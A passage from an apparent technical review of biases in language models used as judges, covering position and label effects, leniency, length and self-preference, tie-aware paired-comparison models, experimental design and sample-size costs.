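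For most of the judges, position bias was weakest when the rubric had three or five options and strongest when it had two or nine. With two options, the study's measure of bias equals the change in the share of high scores when the options are reversed. It averaged 0.172 for Gemma-3-27B, so reversing a two-option rubric would change that judge's pass rate by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

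The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, changing a criterion's position changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

These effects could change which answer a developer selects. Averaging over all ten orders of scores, instead of using only the usual order, changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Bias probably accounts for only part of this, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for any position, yet its top choice still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. At temperature zero, a single order produces mostly whole-number scores, so several of the four candidates may tie for the top score, and averaging over ten orders will break those ties.

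Even the names of the scores have an effect. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score 2,780 answers with a standard rubric, then changed one detail of the rubric at a time. The table shows how many scores changed:

| Judge | Rubric from 5 down to 1 | Letters E to A | Roman numerals i to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
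| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

The judges ran at temperature zero, so chance should account for only a small part of this. Most changes were small. Switching to letters moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.21 points on average, including the scores that didn't change. Many changes offset each other, so for most judges the overall mix of high and low scores stayed much the same. An unstable score therefore isn't necessarily a lenient one. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 with the standard rubric, which would be easy to overlook in a test that measured only stability.

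A change in scores can be an improvement. Adding a model answer worth 5 points to the prompt changed 35% to 46% of the scores on this dataset, more than reordering or relabelling did for most judges. But it also brought the scores closer to those of human graders.

### What each format shows, hides or creates

| Bias | Pairwise grading | Pointwise grading |
|---|---|---|
| Same bonus or penalty for every answer | Hides it, because it cancels | Shows it, if humans have graded some of the same answers |
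| Missed flaws, or a larger bonus for flawed answers | Shows it when the worse answer wins or ties, though position bias can blur the cause | Shows it when known flawed answers pass |
| Preference for a slot | Creates it, and an order swap can expose it | Has no slots if each prompt holds one answer |
| Preference for a confident tone, length or flattery | Often magnifies it, and an order swap doesn't expose it | Usually less affected, but rounding can hide small effects |
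| Scores bunched at the top | Can recover differences that the scores lose | Creates false ties between unequal answers |
| Low standard when both answers are bad | Hides it, unless the prompt offers "both bad" | Shows it when both answers pass |
| Preference for a place in the list of scores | Doesn't arise if the judge only names a winner | Creates it, and shuffling the list can expose it |
| Sensitivity to score labels | Doesn't arise if the judge only names a winner | Creates it, and relabelling the scores can expose it |

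## What experiment can separate position, leniency and real quality?

An experiment that separates position bias from leniency needs to grade the same answers both pairwise and pointwise, because pairwise grading hides a uniformly low standard and pointwise grading can't show a preference for one slot. The experimenters also need to know in advance which answers are flawed.

### Four kinds of pair

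For each question, the experimenter prepares two sound answers and two flawed ones, matched as closely as possible in length and formatting. The flaws should be about equally serious. These answers make four kinds of pair:

1. a sound answer and an exact copy of it
2. two different sound answers
3. one sound answer and one flawed answer
4. two different flawed answers

The experimenter runs the judge on every pair in both orders, at least twice per order, to subtract changes due to chance. For identical answers, both orders give the same prompt, so all the runs are repeats. The pairwise prompt offers "both good" and "both bad" instead of a plain tie. The judge also grades every answer alone, as a pass or a fail.

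Four simple judges would behave as follows. Each of the last three has one extreme fault, and the position-biased judge is accurate when it grades an answer alone.

| What the judge sees | Accurate judging | Pure position bias | Uniformly low standard | Blindness to flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | Both good | First slot, or both good if it notices the copy | Both good | Both good |
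| Two sound answers | Both good | First-first flip | Both good | Both good |
| One sound, one flawed | Sound answer wins twice | First-first flip | Sound answer wins twice | Both good |
| Two flawed answers | Both bad | First-first flip | Both good | Both good |
| A sound answer alone | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A flawed answer alone | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

No single row distinguishes all four judges. The judge with a low standard differs from the accurate one only when it has to say whether a flawed answer is good enough. It also passes the same answers as the judge that is blind to flaws, and only the mixed pairs distinguish those two. With a plain tie option, every judge except the position-biased one would give the same verdict on pairs of two flawed answers.

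If the prompt forbids ties, a judge that misses flaws may choose by position and look purely position-biased. The solo grades still help distinguish the two, because only the judge that misses flaws passes flawed answers. This isn't conclusive, because a judge could notice a flaw when it reads an answer alone but miss it in a longer prompt with two answers.

The closest existing study is the test by Usami and colleagues in which three newer judges declared a tie on every pair of equivalent programs. The test also paired each correct program with one that an exhaustive check had shown to be faulty, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the correct program on all 96 tasks in both orders, and a Qwen3.8 model did so on 95 tasks in one order and 90 in the other. These results match the accurate column where they can be compared, but the study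 had no pairs of faulty programs, no solo grades and no repeats of the same order.

### A model with an order effect and ties

Real judges fall between these extremes, so the experimenter needs a statistical model to estimate how much of each fault a judge has. The Davidson–Beaver model adds ties to the two-parameter model used earlier. Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues (2017) used it in *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* to predict Brazilian league matches, where playing at home corresponds to being shown first.

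Each answer has a strength π. The first slot multiplies an answer's strength by γ, and ν controls how common ties are. When answer i comes first and answer j second, the probabilities are

i wins: γπᵢ / D

j wins: πⱼ / D

tie: ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / D

where D = γπᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ), so that the three add up to one. A judge with no slot preference has γ = 1, and one that favours the second slot has γ below 1.

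Suppose the two answers have strengths 3 and 1, the order effect γ is 2, and the tie parameter ν is 0.5. The tie term is 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87 in both orders. When the stronger answer comes first, its term is 2 × 3 = 6 and the weaker answer's is 1. When the stronger answer comes second, its term is 3 and the weaker answer's is 2 × 1 = 2.

| Order | Stronger answer wins | Tie | Weaker answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
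| Stronger answer first | 6 / 7.87 = 76% | 11% | 13% |
| Stronger answer second | 3 / 5.87 = 51% | 15% | 34% |

If the two calls are independent, the stronger answer wins in both orders on 39.0% of pairs and the weaker one on 4.3%. First-first flips make up 26.0% and second-second flips 6.5%, and the remaining pairs include at least one tie. The parameters can be read back from these shares:

strength ratio = √(39.0 / 4.3) ≈ 3

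order effect = √(26.0 / 6.5) = 2

These are the earlier formulas for d and b without the logarithms. They still work when the prompt allows ties, because the tie term cancels out of both ratios.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that a model with a separate parameter for ties suits these evaluations better than counting each tie as half a win. It also warns that such a model forces the results into one consistent ranking, which distorts them if the judge's preferences are circular.

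The statistical model should be fitted to each verdict separately, along with the slot of each answer. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-written hypotheses, runs both orders but averages the two verdicts before fitting a model with ties. Averaging removes the information needed to estimate γ.

Averaging has another cost, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out. They call the effect of a quality difference on a judge's log-odds its sensitivity. If the fit leaves out position, a position-biased judge looks less sensitive than it is, even when every pair ran in both orders. For answers close in quality, the estimate shrinks by a factor of about

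1 − D²

where D here is the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices between equally good answers. With γ = 2 and no ties, D is 1/3, so the judge loses about 11% of its apparent sensitivity. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and loses 64%.

Position bias can therefore make a judge look less sensitive to flaws than it is. On one dataset, averaging the two orders gave Llama-4-Scout an estimated sensitivity only 54% as high as the estimate from a fit that included position. Leaving position out of the fit can also change rankings. On MT-Bench, it put claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4, whereas human voters and the fit that included position both put GPT-4 first.

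### Why no parameter stands for a low standard

Multiplying both strengths in the example by ten, to 30 and 10, makes every term in the formulas ten times larger, so the probabilities don't change. An equal bonus for every answer therefore cancels here too, and no amount of pairwise data can reveal it. The tie parameter can't measure leniency either, since a judge may declare many ties out of caution.

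Scores can carry this information, but only with help. For answers graded alone, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* uses a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which does have a term for the judge's severity. In that model,

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Lowering the judge's severity by one point and every model's ability by one point leaves the scores unchanged. A lenient judge grading weak answers can therefore give the same scores as a strict judge grading strong ones. Comparing several judges on the same answers shows which are more lenient than the others, but all of them may be too lenient. Labels that don't come from the judges remove the ambiguity because they establish how good the answers are.

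The Davidson–Beaver model also assumes that two excellent answers tie as often as two terrible ones with the same strength ratio. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) shows that this assumption fails in chess. Across 19,453 tournament games between players with similar ratings, draws became more common as the players' average rating rose. The evidence that White's advantage also grows with strength was less conclusive.

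In Glickman's model, each strength is a logarithm, θ = ln π, and the tie term becomes

exp[β₀ + (1 + β₁)(θᵢ + θⱼ)/2]

With β₁ = 0, the chance of a tie doesn't depend on average strength. Suppose instead that β₁ = 1, e^β₀ is 0.5 and there is no order effect. Two answers with θ = 1 then tie 40% of the time, two with θ = 0 tie 20%, and two with θ = −1 tie 8%.

Pairwise data still can't identify a low standard, even if a judge that overrates everything declares more ties. Adding a constant c to every θ changes the tie rates in exactly the same way as raising β₀ by β₁ × c. The judge could be overrating every answer or just be readier to call ties, so the solo grades are still needed to distinguish the two.

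The way to measure ties does change, because a tie rate from sound pairs may not apply to flawed ones. The experimenter should estimate the two rates separately and should not assume that judges follow the chess pattern. Glickman's explanation for that pattern is that strong players make fewer mistakes and neutralise each other's plans, which has no obvious counterpart when a model compares two essays.

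### Identical answers and stricter prompts

Giving a judge two identical answers tests for position bias, but the test is very easy to pass. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which strongly prefers one slot, passed it on ordinary text, with 40 ties. When both answers were blank, however, it named a winner on all 80 calls. Pooling the two sets would give a false-preference rate of 67%, which doesn't measure how the judge handles real answers, so Usami and colleagues report them separately.

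The main study used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of six categories. The judge compared each task's preferred answer with an identical copy and with a rejected answer of similar length. Two prompts set different standards for naming a winner. Under the neutral prompt, the judge had to pick the better response, or call a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. Under the strict prompt, it could name a winner only if that response's advantage was large enough to matter in use.

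The researchers set two requirements in advance. A judge had to show, with 95% confidence, that it names a winner between identical answers less than 5% of the time. It also had to choose the preferred answer often enough that the lower confidence bound reached 75%, with ties counted as misses. They later ran the same tasks on two newer judges, which are the last four rows here:

| Judge | Prompt | Identical pairs with a winner | Preferred answer chosen | Lower bound |
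|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 0 of 102 | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.8 | strict | 0 of 102 | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 82.4% |

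The first two judges never preferred one of two identical answers, but both missed the 75% threshold with the strict prompt. Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a percentage point, which is weak evidence that the strict prompt makes that judge useless. The newer judges passed with either prompt, except gpt-oss-120b, which failed with the neutral prompt. It preferred one of two identical answers 2 times out of 102, too many to rule out a true rate above 5%.

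On identical pairs, the neutral prompt produced no false preferences in the first two judges, so a stricter prompt could not improve on it. The stricter prompt helped only in the earlier controlled study, where equally good answers differed in wording. There, it removed Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences but nearly halved the judge's detection of the smallest quality gap. An evaluator deciding whether a stricter prompt is worth the loss in detection therefore needs pairs of equally good answers with different wording as well as identical pairs.

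A stricter prompt could make a judge more cautious or worse at telling answers apart. On the 102 tasks, Qwen2.5-32B's results look mostly like caution. Out of 204 verdicts, its ties rose from 1 to 67 and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, so when it named a winner, it was right more often (88% against 83%). Qwen3.6-35B also called more ties, but its wrong choices rose from 23 to 28, which caution alone doesn't explain, though the increase is small enough to be noise.

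The strict prompt's effect also depended on order. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's success from 87% to 46% in one order, but only from 78% to 72% in the other. Comparing the prompts in a single order could have made the strict prompt look either very harmful or nearly harmless.

A judge can also pass overall but do poorly on one category of task. In a larger test with Qwen3.5-35B, the judge named no winner on any of 485 identical pairs. With the strict prompt, it chose the preferred answer in 80% of its verdicts overall, but in only 38% on tasks that tested precise instruction following.

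### What the mitigation study adds

Soumik's study of bias mitigation, published in April 2026, also used identical pairs. Its five judges, which ran in spring 2025, showed a net lean of at most 0.04 towards either slot, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same slot. Soumik concluded that position bias is now negligible.

That holds for identical answers, but the same judges were noticeably sensitive to order on real ones. The study had each judge compare 400 MT-Bench pairs in a single order, then again in both orders, with disagreements counted as ties. The share of ties rose from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, from 4% to 17% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the added ties must be pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. Chance probably accounts for few of them, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.1.

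The most successful mitigation combined step-by-step reasoning, scores on five criteria and judging each pair in both orders. It raised agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Soumik added only step-by-step reasoning to the basic prompt, Claude declared ties on 14 of the 400 pairs, down from 98.

On LLMBar, where one answer in every pair is better, counting a judge's conflicting verdicts across the two orders as a tie lowered agreement with the labels for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 points. Having Claude reason before judging, without swapping the order, raised its agreement from 74% to 87%.

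Better agreement with people doesn't show which of a judge's faults a mitigation has fixed. The combined method brought Claude's verdicts closer to people's, but Claude's preference for formatted text rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 on the same scale.

### Biases that survive a swap

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length, formatting or authorship, so a judge's bias toward any of these features appears as a preference for the same answer in both orders. Each of these biases needs a control that changes the feature without changing the content.

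To test the effect of formatting, Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type, in both orders. The preference for formatting was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two annotators, but the gap between them and those judges is large.

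Testing for length bias needs two controls, because a longer answer may also be more complete. When the longer version added only elaboration, Llama favoured it by 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, by 0.12. When the shorter version was a copy with content removed, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. However, the complete version was always in the first slot, so a preference for that slot would have raised the scores.

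It is tempting to skip these controls and add a length term to the statistical model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work when each answer has its own strength and a fixed length. The judge responds to

apparent quality = θ + c × x

where θ is the answer's true quality, x its length and c the judge's taste for length. Adding δ × x to every θ and subtracting δ from c leaves the apparent quality of every answer unchanged. A swap identifies the position effect because the slot varies while the answer stays the same, but the answer's length never varies. On 48 sets of real verdicts, changing c made no difference to how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

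Such a model separates quality from length by assuming that they are unrelated, which works when the assumption is true. In a test with 30 answers per question and length assigned independently of quality, Llama-3.1-8B identified 82% of the five best answers with the correction, up from 50% without it. The correction made results worse on two public datasets, where longer answers tended to be better.

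Writing the same content at two lengths separates the effect of length (x) from real quality (θ), because quality stays fixed while length changes. A small set of trusted labels can also show whether a correction helps. With at least ten labelled answers, the researchers' test never approved a harmful correction.

Leaderboards make it somewhat easier to separate the effect of length from quality. Liu and colleagues give each model a single strength across all prompts, so the length of its answers varies while its strength doesn't. But if a model's longest answers are also its best, the length term will still absorb some real quality.

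### Controls for self-preference

A judge's preference for its own answers raises the same difficulty, because an answer's author never changes. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates that GPT-4 favours models from its own family by 0.41 on the log-odds scale. The study describes its data as GPT-4 verdicts. If GPT-4 was the only judge, the data can't distinguish this preference from OpenAI's models writing better answers. The estimate would then depend on the penalty used in fitting.

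Many studies control for real quality by using questions with known answers and counting how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Quality can't explain that preference, but a judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeping the competing right answer. They count as self-preference only the support the judge gives its own wrong answer beyond what it gives the other model's.

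On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33% probability of being better and other models' wrong answers 38%, so the 33% is not evidence of self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B did favour its own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It gave them 65%, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Most of the apparent favouritism was therefore a general failure to reject wrong answers. In the four-pair design, the equivalent control compares how often flawed answers by each of several authors, including the judge itself, beat the same sound answer.

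### Sample size and cost

With 100 questions, the design needs 1,600 pairwise calls (four pairs, two orders, two runs) and 400 solo grades, or 800 if the judge grades each answer twice. Soumik paid about $0.001 to judge one pair in both orders with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, the pairwise calls would cost about $0.80 with Gemini or $12 with Claude. Writing the flawed answers and checking the labels will probably cost far more.

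The number of questions needed depends on the measure. If a judge shows no false preferences on 59 identical pairs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 5%. One false preference raises the number of pairs needed to 93, and two raise it to 124, so gpt-oss-120b failed with two in 102 pairs. If a judge shows none in 485 pairs, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

Stable wins reveal a quality gap much more efficiently than flips do. Take the judge from the worked example, with γ = 2 and ν = 0.5:

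| Strength ratio | Flips, share of all pairs | One given answer (the stronger, if they differ) wins twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal answers) | 41% | 16% |
| 3 | 33% | 39% |

An experimenter would need about 520 pairs of each kind to detect the change in flips with 80% power, but only about 57 to detect the change in stable wins. A set of 100 questions could therefore show that this judge detects the flaws, but comparing flip rates between sound and mixed pairs would probably be inconclusive.

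Comparing two prompts or mitigations takes more data, because most verdicts stay the same. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect a difference in agreement of 4 to 5 percentage points. Solo grades are also fairly imprecise in small samples. If a judge passes half of 100 flawed answers, the 95% interval for its pass rate runs from about 40% to 60%.

### Predicting flips from one order

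Running both orders doubles the number of pairwise calls, so reliably predicting which verdicts will change after a swap would save money. In October 2026, Shaik and colleagues tried to do this from the first run alone. They trained a linear classifier on a judge's internal activations, recorded just before it gave its verdict.

The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen flip than to a randomly chosen stable pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, the classifier scored from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A comparison classifier, which used the judge's stated confidence, verdict probabilities and first choice, along with the lengths of the answers, scored between 0.51 and 0.78.

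The flips the classifier predicted seem to be real order effects. On a subset of 100 pairs, judging the answers again in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping them changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. The classifier also worked on MT-Bench without retraining, scoring 0.69 to 0.85.

The method needs access to a model's activations, which rules out closed models, and the researchers tested only four small open ones. They also didn't measure how many calls it would save. An evaluator could swap only the pairs with a high predicted risk of flipping, but a predictor that scores 0.62 would miss many flips. Even for Qwen3-8B, the evaluator would first have to run a sample of pairs in both orders to check how accurate the predictions are on their task.
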